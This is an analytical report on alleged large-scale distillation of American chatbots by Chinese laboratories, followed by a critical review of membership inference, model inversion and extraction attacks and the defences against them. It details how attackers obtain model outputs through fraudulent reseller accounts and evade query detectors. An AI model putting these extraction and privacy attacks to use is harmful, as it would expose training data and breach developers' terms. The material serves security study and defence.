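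American developers also trained on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions pirated books and scraped articles. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, but keeping pirated copies was not. Much like the developers now, the authors complained that a company had used their work to build something that could compete with them. Tom's Hardware also cites a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot publishes its models for others to use, so this may not have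 broken any rules.

A third criticism is that the companies are describing a breach of contract rather than theft. The Straits Times points out that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, and the usual remedies against a customer who breaks those terms are a closed account or a civil lawsuit. The charge of intellectual property theft is harder to support because American copyright protects works by human authors, which a model's answers mostly are not, and OpenAI's terms assign the rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it.

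The developers can reply that the accused did more than break an agreement. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, and says the laboratories got in through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts, one with more than 20,000 at a time. Obtaining a service under a false identity may well be unlawful whatever the customer does with it. But this argument concerns how the firm got access, so it would not apply to a firm that collected the same answers through honest accounts.

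Security researchers use "attack" more loosely than politicians do. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a model on Amazon's service in 2016, they called it an attack, although the model was their own and they had paid for the queries. Unauthorised distillation is a form of extraction, so it is an attack in that technical sense. In a congressional hearing, the word suggests a break-in, which even OpenAI denies happened. It fits OpenAI's September case best, because the operators wanted something the company had deliberately withheld, and least well where somebody collected ordinary answers that OpenAI or Anthropic would sell to any approved customer.

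### The response in Washington

The US government adopted the developers' description within two months. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, published a memo on "coordinated campaigns" that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as quoted by ASIS International, an association for security professionals. Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) covered the plans that followed. Six days after the memo, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) announced an inquiry into the growing use of Chinese models and the copying of American ones. A critical commentary from Fudan University notes that both chambers of Congress were working on legislation and that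 the developers were coordinating through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of Kimi K3 compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. The same month, American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing concrete.

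The September advisory mostly advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) quotes CISA's acting director urging AI companies to protect their platforms immediately. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

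The American government has so far acted mainly on chips. On 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping expected to meet, it announced further restrictions on China's access to them. The Commerce Department also put seven Southeast Asian companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. According to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, the department cited a risk that the seven would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba denied that its subsidiary had ever done so. The department did not cite distillation as a reason, and when Reuters asked about it on 17 November, the department only pointed to earlier statements such as Bessent's. In China, developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of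 a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

### How much a copy learns

Early experiments suggested that distillation was superficial. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters at first found the copies competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. The copies reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but lacked its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a weak developer would gain more from building a better base model than from collecting more answers to imitate.

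Training on another model's reasoning transcripts can improve a model's performance in mathematics. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues took an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on only 1,000 problems paired with a Gemini model's reasoning transcripts. The training took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips. On the 30 problems of a hard American school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when they also made it reason for longer, compared with 18 for the Gemini model.

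A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the Qwen model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. Training on the transcripts made it apply that knowledge through longer reasoning and checks of its own work. The result is more consistent with the 2023 finding than it seems, because it still depended on a strong base model. Base models were much stronger by 2025, so a copier could get more out of them with far less data.

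DeepSeek's paper on R1 (2025) examines the choice that matters most to a developer, whether to copy a stronger model or do the work itself. DeepSeek trained one version of another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and a second version on 800,000 examples collected with R1. On the same competition, the first version solved 47.0% of the problems, the second 72.6%, and R1 itself 79.8%. Copying was cheaper and gave better results for a model of this size. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so permission was not in dispute, but the method would work the same way on a rival's transcripts.

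Later work has moved beyond mathematics. In a February 2026 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents that solve programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model. Such projects transfer a chosen skill to a smaller system. The Straits Times reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

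All of these copies were much smaller than the leading models. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model like Kimi K3, which its developer's own training has already brought close to the target model. Copying may help less there, because a model that can already solve nearly everything the target can has little left to learn from it. But it may still help a great deal with long agentic tasks, which Anthropic says all three laboratories targeted.

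### How much of a rival's progress comes from copying

Most of the policy dispute depends on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up, which nobody outside the accused firms knows. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese firms' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Better protection of American models would restore much of the lead if the official is right, but would slow the Chinese firms only a little if the other two are right. If distillation is only one factor, the developers' argument about chip limits is also much weaker.

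The published volumes are consistent with either view. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3's base model. But the later stages of training use far less data and have the most effect on reasoning and coding. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number, while DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. On these figures, "core" is a more believable description of MiniMax's strategy than of DeepSeek's, unless DeepSeek took much more by routes that Anthropic could not see.

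Costs are also a poor guide to the extent of copying. The three agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. But DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. V3 therefore cost more than $5.6 million to develop, but the omission doesn't show how much of the difference was spent on copying.

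The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 in June 2026, and K3 was out by late July. A large model's basic training takes months, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, the Fable 5 data can't account for the underlying model. It can have affected only the last few weeks of work, though those weeks may have mattered a lot.

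The accused firms could measure how much copying helped by training the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. Suppose a firm's previous model scored 40 on some test, its new one scores 60, and the version without copied answers scores 55. Copying would then account for a quarter of the improvement. This might overstate its importance, because a firm that couldn't copy would have spent the time and money on other ways to improve the model. A better measure is how much later the firm would have reached 60 without copying.

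No accused firm has an obvious reason to publish such a test, but others could approximate it. Several Chinese developers release their models openly, sometimes including the base version from before the later stages of training. A university with enough computing power could train one of these base versions with and without a few million exchanges from a consenting American developer, then compare both results with the model the Chinese firm released. If the version trained without the exchanges nearly matched the released model, copying would seem convenient rather than necessary. The American developers could also run this experiment themselves, and they have the best data for it.

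The crackdown may provide another test, since Chinese models should fall behind if they depend on answers from American models and lose access to them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that American developers and the US government were both clamping down on the methods these firms had relied on. But the firms are also losing access to chips, so it would be unclear which loss had caused a slowdown. If the clampdown did cut them off and they still kept pace, that would be strong evidence against the view that copying is the core of what they do.

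## Whether the attacks reveal real training data

Attackers who use membership inference or inversion want the records a model learned from, whereas the firms accused of copying chatbots want its abilities. Ye and colleagues claim that both attacks work about as well with generated data as with the target's real data. That would matter because, as *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) points out, attacks with shadow models make the "arguably unrealistic" assumption that the attacker has samples closely resembling the training data, and attacks without such samples often do worse. In the experiments, attacks using generated data came fairly close to those using real data on some measures. But neither identified many members, and some of the reconstructions may reflect the generator more than the target.

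### The surrogate as a shadow model

The attacker starts with the generated dataset from the extraction attack, already split into training and test parts. The surrogate was trained only on the training part, so it can serve as the shadow model, with the training part as members and the test part as non-members. A classifier, here called the attack model, learns to distinguish the two from the surrogate's confidence vectors and the correct labels. To check whether a photograph of a mole was in the training data of the hospital's classifier, the attacker sends it to that classifier once and gives the output to the attack model.

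This works only if the target responds to its own training photographs the way the surrogate responds to generated ones. Ye and colleagues expect it to, because the two models behave alike. But two models can give the same labels without having memorized particular images to the same extent. How much a network overfits depends on which images it was trained on and how many times, and the 83.7% agreement on CIFAR-10 is little evidence about either.

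The noisy copies may also make it harder for the attack model to learn the difference between members and non-members. The attacker adds them before splitting the data, and on CIFAR-10 they outnumber the original generated images by 24 to 1, so many of the surrogate's "non-members" are almost identical to its members. The copies still helped overall, raising the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.49 to 0.54.

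If the target returns only labels, the attacker does not need the attack model. He adds more and more noise to the photograph until its label changes. Models tend to assign higher confidence to images they were trained on, so a photograph that keeps its label under heavy noise is more likely to be a member of the training set. The attacker sets a noise threshold and counts a photograph as a member if its label changes only above that threshold.

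A model will also classify a textbook melanoma correctly under a lot of noise, whether or not the hospital trained on that photograph. Unlike LiRA, a single noise threshold can't account for how easy each photograph is to classify. The method also takes many queries. Testing 20 noisy copies at each of 10 noise levels would take 200 queries per photograph, compared with one when the target returns confidence vectors. Ye and colleagues report no separate results for this version.

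### How many members the attack finds

In the main experiments, Ye and colleagues compared their attack with a much better-informed one, in which the attacker knew the target's architecture and had its real training and test data, but did not know which records were in which set. The researchers also tried data made of random pixels or random words. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a TPR of 1% at 1% FPR.

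| Dataset | AUC: generated | AUC: real | AUC: random noise | TPR at 1% FPR: generated | TPR at 1% FPR: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Melanoma | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| BBC news | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| IMDB | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 3.6% | 5.2% |

The attack with generated data has nearly as high a TPR as the attack with real data, but both miss about 95% of the members or more. Its AUC is clearly lower. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.17 above guessing with real data and only 0.04 above with generated data. The attack with generated data did about as well on PET, a dataset that Ye and colleagues made themselves, with an AUC of 0.53 and a TPR of 4.5%. On MNIST, neither attack did much better than guessing, probably because the model handles new digits as well as the ones it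 trained on.

Suppose an insurer has photographs of 10,000 customers, and 100 of them are in the hospital's training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members. At the CIFAR-10 rate of 3.2%, it finds about 3 of the 100 members. A flag raises a customer's chance of being a member only from 1% to about 3%, so the insurer has learned very little about any of the 102 flagged customers.

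Ye and colleagues also ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models instead of one. The AUC rose to 0.74 and the TPR at 1% FPR to 24.7%. The insurer would now find about 25 of the 100 members along with the same 99 false alarms, so about one flag in five would be right. At a stricter 0.1% FPR, the TPR was 2.7%, so the insurer would find about 3 members along with 10 false alarms, and still only about one flag in five would be right.

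This is the best evidence for the claim, because the attacker with 256 shadow models did better than the one with real data and a single shadow model. Training more shadow models takes computing time but no new data, and probably no new queries, since the attacker can train them all on images the target has already labelled. However, Ye and colleagues tried this on only one dataset, and they did not test an attacker with both real data and 256 shadow models. They also don't explain how they combined the models' outputs.

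An attacker's confidence in a flag should also depend on what he knew beforehand. If he already thinks there is a 50% chance that someone was a patient, a flag from the single-model attack raises it to 76%, and one from the 256-model attack raises it to 96%. The attack is therefore a poor way to search a large population for patients, but it could confirm a strong suspicion about one person. The 256-model attack would flag only a quarter of the real patients, so the absence of a flag would be weak evidence that someone was not a patient.

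### An accuracy that does not fit

Ye and colleagues also report an accuracy of 72.6% for the single-model attack on CIFAR-10, much better than an AUC of 0.54 would suggest. The usual explanation for such a gap is an unbalanced test set. If 72.6% of the test records were members, an attack that labeled every record a member would be 72.6% accurate, with an AUC of 0.5.

The F1 score rules this out. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of members found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of members missed. With 1,000 test records, an accuracy of 72.6% means 274 errors, and the reported F1 of 0.69 then implies a TP of about 305. The test set therefore has at least 305 members, and at most 579 if all 274 errors were missed members. Members make up no more than 57.9% of the test set, well short of 72.6%.

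If 500 of the 1,000 are members, the attack finds 61% of them and wrongly flags about 16% of the non-members. This is the point (0.16, 0.61) on the curve that plots TPR against FPR. The area under the straight lines from (0, 0) to that point and on to (1, 1) is about 0.73. The curve for a sensible score lies on or above those lines, so the AUC should be at least 0.73. Any other split that fits the figures gives at least 0.72.

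An AUC of 0.54 is still mathematically possible, but only with a very strange ranking. Among the records the attack flagged, most non-members would have to score higher than nearly all members. Among the records it didn't flag, most members would have to score lower than nearly all non-members. It is more likely that the accuracy and the AUC come from different test data, or that one of them is a mistake. The CIFAR-10 result without noisy copies is also odd. The accuracy was 33.6%, so an attacker could have been right 66.4% of the time by reversing every answer, yet the AUC was 0.49. Accuracy deserves the least weight here because it is the least informative measure of whether an attacker can identify anyone.

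### Stronger attacks on better-trained models

An attacker with generated data is unlikely to do better than a specialist with real data and a large budget, so the strongest attacks in the literature give a rough upper limit on what such an attacker could achieve. Jebreel and Sánchez gave LiRA 256 shadow models and data from the same distribution as the target's, but made the rest of the test more realistic. They trained the targets with standard measures against overfitting, such as randomly cropping and flipping the images, which weakened the attack considerably. For the image classifiers, they also tried transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on a large general collection and adapts it to the task. This weakened the attack further and made the targets more accurate. A hospital with a few thousand photographs would probably use transfer learning anyway.

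Jebreel and Sánchez also changed how the attacker sets the threshold. To get an FPR of exactly 1%, an evaluator needs to know which records the target trained on. A real attacker doesn't know that, so he has to choose a threshold that gives 1% on his shadow models and hope it does the same on the target. They found that the actual FPR often differed from the intended one. When members made up 10% of the candidates or less, the share of flags that were correct often fell from nearly 100% to far less. An attacker whose shadow models have only seen generated images would probably have more trouble, because he is calibrating on images that differ from the ones he wants to test. The figure of 99 false alarms holds only if his threshold gives the intended FPR on the target.

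The flagged records also changed from one run to the next. Jebreel and Sánchez cite an earlier comparison of six leading attacks at 0.1% FPR. Typically, fewer than 40% of the records flagged by either of two runs of the same attack were flagged by both, except for one simple attack that involves no randomness. An insurer who acted on a single run would therefore accuse a partly random group of customers. LiRA's ranking of the records was more stable than the set it flagged.

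Language models are even harder to attack. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to their size. Developers train larger models on more data and show them each document fewer times, so a single document has less effect on the model. Some studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they compared old documents with ones published after the model's training ended, so their attacks could succeed by recognising newer writing. The image sets used to test the agents that design membership attacks have much the same flaw.

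Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether earlier results were weak because the attacks were weak. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from the web, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target. With one pass through the training data, which is common for large models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. More passes made the attack more successful. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Small classifiers usually train for many passes, so in this respect the hospital's model is more exposed than a chatbot.

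LiRA was more accurate at the top of its ranking. Of the 1,000 documents it ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 for a random choice, since half of all the candidates were members. But if only 1% of the candidates had been members, the same cut-off would have let in 99 times as many non-members per member, and about 2.4% of the flagged documents would have been members. For many documents, LiRA's classification could also change with the random order of the training data.

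Hayes and colleagues then tried to get the model to reproduce the 713 documents. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest document, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the right continuation. Knowing that a document was in the training data did not help an attacker recover its text. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact figures may not apply to those.

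Recent attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* combine weak signals from many records to test whether a whole dataset was in the training data. If the scores follow bell curves and the records are independent, averaging the scores of 100 records raises an AUC of 0.54 to 0.84, and averaging 400 raises it to 0.98. A hospital that suspects a company of training on its photographs could therefore learn a lot from an attack that is nearly useless against any one patient. The hospital would need a comparison set of the same kind of photographs, because averaging also magnifies irrelevant differences, such as those between two cameras.

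### Turning scores back into inputs

Inversion can target a single record, a typical member of a class or, as Wang and Luan note, the general distribution of the data. Ye and colleagues mainly attempt the first, which is the hardest. The attacker sends each generated image x to the target model and stores it with the confidence vector T(x). He then trains an inversion network to produce the image from the vector. If a patient posts her confidence scores online, he feeds them to this network and gets a picture.

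The reconstructed picture can contain no more information about the patient than the scores do. The melanoma classifier returns two scores that add up to 1, so the attacker has to reconstruct an image of 3,072 numbers from a single number. Ye and colleagues give mean squared error as the training loss for the attack with real data. A network trained this way minimizes its error by returning the average of the training images with roughly the same scores. If their own network works similarly, it produces the same picture for every patient with a melanoma score of 0.81.

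In the table, "right class" is the share of reconstructions that the target assigned to the same class as the original.

| Dataset | Error: generated | Error: real | Error: random noise | Right class: generated | Right class: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.061 | 0.042 | 1.201 | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.316 | 0.283 | 0.572 | 60.8% | 67.1% |
| Melanoma | 0.174 | 0.168 | 0.220 | 78.1% | 79.6% |
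| BBC news | 0.627 | 0.475 | 1.469 | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| IMDB | 0.883 | 0.826 | 1.611 | 61.7% | 60.8% |

Generated data do nearly as well as real data here, so the claim of Ye and colleagues holds up better for inversion than for membership inference. But the errors are hard to interpret. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey square is off by at most 0.5 at any pixel, so its mean squared error can't exceed 0.25, and both CIFAR-10 attacks would be worse than that. Ye and colleagues may have used a different scale, but they don't state one or give the error of a trivial guess. On melanoma, even the network trained on static came fairly close, with an error of 0.220.

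The text results are more puzzling. One BBC article begins with a survey of 2,000 people, more than half of whom said they worried about the privacy of electronic tags. The reconstruction starts "More than half of 2.0 people surveyed said they had privacy problems", which follows the original almost word for word. But the inversion network is supposed to receive only the classifier's five scores, for business, politics, entertainment, science and sport. Many articles about technology would get nearly the same scores, and nothing in those scores indicates a survey or the number 2,000.

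The problem is clearer with the film reviews, because each review's two scores add up to 1 and so amount to a single number. To seven decimal places, that number has 10 million possible values, far too few to identify one review among all those that someone could write. But the reconstruction of a review of a zombie film reproduces most of its first sentence, with "monster" in place of "zombie". Even the network trained on random words, which should contain no information about film reviews, produced a reconstruction that begins with the same words as the original, "If the crew behind zombie".

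The attack as described can't explain this. The inversion networks may have received more than the scores, such as the target's internal representation of the text. GPT-4 might have been trained on the reviews and written a close copy that the network memorised, but that would not explain the results from the network trained on random words. The text results are not good evidence that an outsider could recover a private document until someone reproduces them from the scores alone.

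The attack is much simpler when the target returns only labels. The attacker picks a generated image that the target has assigned to the class and presents it as a typical example. The attacker made this image before querying the target, which contributed only the label.

### Searching a generator for a face

The other way to use a generator for inversion is to search it. Most later attacks follow the pattern that Zhang and colleagues set with faces in 2019. In the usual notation, the attacker looks for the latent vector w, the generator's list of input numbers, that minimises

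−log P(y | G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w),

where P(y | G(w)) is the probability that the target assigns to person y when it sees the generated picture G(w). The first term is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 but only 0.1 at 0.9, and the second, with weight λ, penalises unrealistic pictures. The attacker starts with a random w, makes a small change that lowers the total, and repeats this many times. With white-box access, he can calculate the best direction for each change.

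Neither term compares the picture with a photograph of the person. A search can fully succeed by finding a realistic face that the target misclassifies as y, even if it looks nothing like y. Better generators make such errors harder to notice, because early attacks produced a blur when they went wrong, while modern ones produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody in the training data. An attack could likewise produce a realistic lesion that matches none in the training data, and hardly anyone could tell by looking.

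Researchers usually check the results with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target. They count a reconstruction as successful if this classifier also recognises the person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that the check is unreliable because both classifiers learned the same task from the same data and so tend to make the same mistakes. They compare these mistakes to a type of adversarial example in which an image changes completely but the classifier still gives it the same label.

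To test this, they took reconstructions that did not look like the intended person and gave them to the second classifier. In one experiment, it still recognised 89% of them as that person. When they gave it photographs of strangers, each paired at random with one of the people, it recognised the stranger as that person less than 1% of the time. The reconstructed faces evidently contained something that both classifiers responded to but people did not.

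Ho and colleagues then re-scored 27 attack set-ups with a different judge, Gemini 2.0. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the person and asked whether all the images showed the same person. On real photographs, Gemini recognised 94% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted 4% of mismatched ones. The table gives some of the results. PPA, IFGMI, PLGMI and LOMMA are inversion attacks, and the target is the same within each attack.

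| Attack | What the generator learned from | Success by the usual check | Gemini saw a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | faces from a general photo collection | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | faces from a general photo collection | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | faces from the target's own collection | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | faces from a general photo collection | 88.7% | 48.5% |
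| LOMMA | faces from the target's own collection | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| LOMMA | faces from a general photo collection | 63.1% | 55.3% |

The usual check can be badly misleading. When the attack used a generator trained on works of art, the check gave it a 72.5% success rate, while Gemini found a match in 1.6% of cases. That is lower than the rate at which Gemini wrongly matches photographs of strangers, so Gemini's results give no evidence that the attack recovered anyone.

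But the re-scored results still suggest that inversion reveals some real training data. A 28.4% match rate is well above Gemini's error rate, and in the best set-up Gemini matched the image to the right person four times out of five. A face recogniser that reveals even a quarter of its training faces has a serious leak. Gemini may misjudge artificial faces more often than real ones, although Ho and colleagues report that its judgements agreed well with human ones.

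The results also bear on whether a general-purpose generator can replace data like the target's. In every comparison of this kind, a generator trained on faces from the target's own collection recovered more people than one trained on other photographs. A general-purpose generator has been trained on a great many faces, but researchers often run these tests on photographs of celebrities, and the generator may be able to draw a film star from the name alone. An attacker could then get a good likeness without learning anything from the target. Ye and colleagues did not test faces, so their results don't show how large this effect would be.

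*DiffMI* (2025), a paper on inverting face recognisers with diffusion models, defends checking results with recognisers that the attack never used. It argues that flaws specific to one model should not carry over to others, so a match on those is stronger evidence that the attacker has the right identity. The experiments by Ho and colleagues show that such flaws can carry over, at least between classifiers trained on the same people. The argument is more convincing for recognisers trained on different data.

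*DiffMI* also points out that an attacker may want to impersonate somebody. If a reconstructed face unlocks the victim's account on another system, it matters little to the victim that the face looks like someone else. The right measure of this harm is whether other recognisers match the face to the victim, and Gemini's assessment is irrelevant. If the attacker wants to know what the victim looks like, Gemini's assessment is the right measure and the recognisers' matches are irrelevant. The two papers disagree partly because they address different harms, and a high score on the measure for one harm doesn't establish the other.

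### What a typical example can expose

Most of the targets that Ye and colleagues attacked recognize categories, such as "melanoma" and "cat", rather than individuals, so any realistic example counts as correct. Ho and colleagues included one such target, a dog-breed classifier, for which the usual check and Gemini gave similar success rates of 82.0% and 74.6%. This is probably because the attacker only needs an image of a dog of the right breed, which a good generator can produce. A successful attack then shows that the generator and the target represent the breed similarly, but reveals nothing about the dogs in the training data.

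A useful test would compare each reconstruction with the target model's training images and with other images of the same class from outside the training set. If the reconstructions are no closer to the training images than to the others, the attack shows only what melanomas generally look like, which is already public knowledge. Ye and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

They argue that even a typical example of a class can expose someone. Suppose a classifier has a class for a rare condition, and locals know that only a few people in the area have been treated for it. A typical image of the class might then help somebody identify them. In a small class, what the classifier learned can also depend heavily on individual patients. If all three patients with a condition had it on a tattooed forearm, the classifier might learn to associate the tattoo with the disease, and a search that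 maximised its confidence could produce an image that shows the tattoo.

This is a real risk for the search method, but the reply applies poorly to Ye and colleagues' own label-only attack. Their attacker chooses among pictures that the generator made without any information about the patients, so a tattoo would appear only by chance. The class name, which the hospital has probably published, already reveals that the hospital treats the condition. The generator is also least likely to depict a rare disease correctly, so the picture might mislead anyone who relied on it.

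### What depends on the answer in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. If a trained model is anonymous, the regulation does not apply to it, although it did apply to the records used in training. Otherwise, the model's owner needs a legal basis for keeping and using it, and patients may be able to demand that the owner remove their data.

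The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024 of 17 December 2024. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* reports that the EDPB rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and told authorities to decide case by case. According to the EDPB's (2025) presentation for the EU's cybersecurity agency, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data by querying it.

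According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the owner must show with evidence that the likelihood is "insignificant". Slaughter and May's *AI Development Meets GDPR* adds that authorities should also consider older European guidance on anonymisation, whose criteria are whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer something about them. Fox Rothschild's *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024) lists what an authority may examine, including how the developer chose the data, what it did to reduce overfitting, and whether it tested the model against current attacks, including membership inference and inversion.

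Membership inference fits the two conditions awkwardly. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* describes it as a way of extracting personal data, but the attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training set. Membership can still be personal data. If every patient in the training set had skin cancer, membership reveals a diagnosis, and the older guidance covers that sort of inference. The authority would have to decide whether a flag that raises the chance of membership from 1% to 3% is "insignificant". A rise to 20%, as with 256 shadow models, would be much harder to dismiss.

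Whether inversion reveals real training data depends on what the model classifies. According to Ho and colleagues, the published success rates for attacks on face recognisers are inflated, but most of their own lower figures are still far from insignificant, so a company could not rely on them to call such a model anonymous. The owner of a melanoma classifier has a better case for anonymity, because a picture of a typical melanoma that matches no patient is not information about anyone. A classifier with very small classes would need a closer look.

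Generated data matter under the GDPR even if the attacks remain weak. The regulation's test of whether someone is identifiable considers the means that people are reasonably likely to use, including their cost. A hospital could once have argued that outsiders lacked the skin photographs needed to train a shadow model or an inversion network. That argument is weaker now that anyone can generate such images, so the hospital has to argue instead that the attacks reveal little. It can measure how much they reveal by running the attack with real data. It should repeat the test several times, because two runs of a membership attack may flag different patients.

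## Whether the attacks can be detected or blunted

If a hospital cannot show that its classifier reveals little information, it can try to limit what the classifier reveals. Ye and colleagues doubt this is easy. They expect an attacker to replace any generated picture that a filter catches, and in their tests noise in the target's answers had little effect on two of the three attacks. Thesia and Suthar agree that each generated query looks ordinary on its own, but argue that the order of the queries reveals the attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have nearly stopped the most damaging way of copying their chatbots.

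These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the attacks differ in how many queries they take and how detailed the model's outputs must be. Extraction takes thousands of queries, which an owner can count and compare. Membership inference may take only one query per person, so the best protection is to change how the model is trained. Inversion of a single record requires detailed scores, which the owner can withhold.

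### Recognising generated inputs

The hospital could check each incoming photograph and reject any that seem AI-generated. GPT-4o identified about half of the generated data when Ye and colleagues tested it. They did not report how often it mistook real data for generated data, the error that would affect honest users. If it mistook 5% of real photographs for generated ones, a dermatologist who submitted 20 a day would have one rejected a day on average. Using GPT-4o would also require the hospital to send its patients' photographs to another company.

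Ye and colleagues give two reasons why losing half the data would not hurt the attacker much. The first is that their attack is not very sensitive to the number of generated samples, but their results support this only for handwritten digits. Halving the samples per class from 300 to 150 lowered the surrogate's score by 1 percentage point on digits, 8 on news items and 11 on CIFAR-10. The second, stronger reason is that the attacker can generate more. The 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 took only about 10 hours, so a filter that caught half of them would add another 10. A much better detector could make a real difference, since one that caught 99% would stretch the work to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

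The noisy copies should be easier to detect than the generated pictures, because so many of them come from the same original. No honest customer needs to submit thousands of increasingly noisy versions of one picture. The owner could look for near-duplicates without deciding whether any picture is synthetic. The surrogate is much less accurate without the copies, so blocking them should weaken the attack. Ye and colleagues did not test this defence. It would not affect the simpler method of Shi and colleagues, which sends each image once.

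Checking queries cannot take away what an attacker has before sending any. Even if the detector were perfect, someone using Shi and colleagues' method would still have a decent classifier of cats and lorries. The detector would protect what can be learned only from the target, such as its particular mistakes and its classifications of subjects that generators draw badly.

### Watching the order of queries

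An owner can also look at all the queries from one account together. PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one that received the same label. Among honest users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time spaced their queries artificially, so their distances did not follow the curve, and PRADA caught all of them without a false alarm in the paper's tests. Pictures from a modern generator are spread out much like real photographs, so their distances look like those of an honest user.

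Thesia and Suthar propose a detector for such attacks, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, which makes two checks. In the agreement check, several small models, each trained on part of the owner's data, also classify the query. If few of them agree with the main model, the query is probably close to a decision boundary, where an attacker trying to extract the model learns the most.

The drift check represents each query as a point whose coordinates are the values in the main model's next-to-last layer. It then takes the step from each query to the next and calculates the cosine of the angle between that step and the following one. The cosine is 1 if both steps point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if the second reverses the first. A high average over recent queries suggests that someone is searching in a particular direction.

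Thesia and Suthar tested several defences against their own attack, DiMEx, on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | 68.2% | 3.5% | 27.0 ms |
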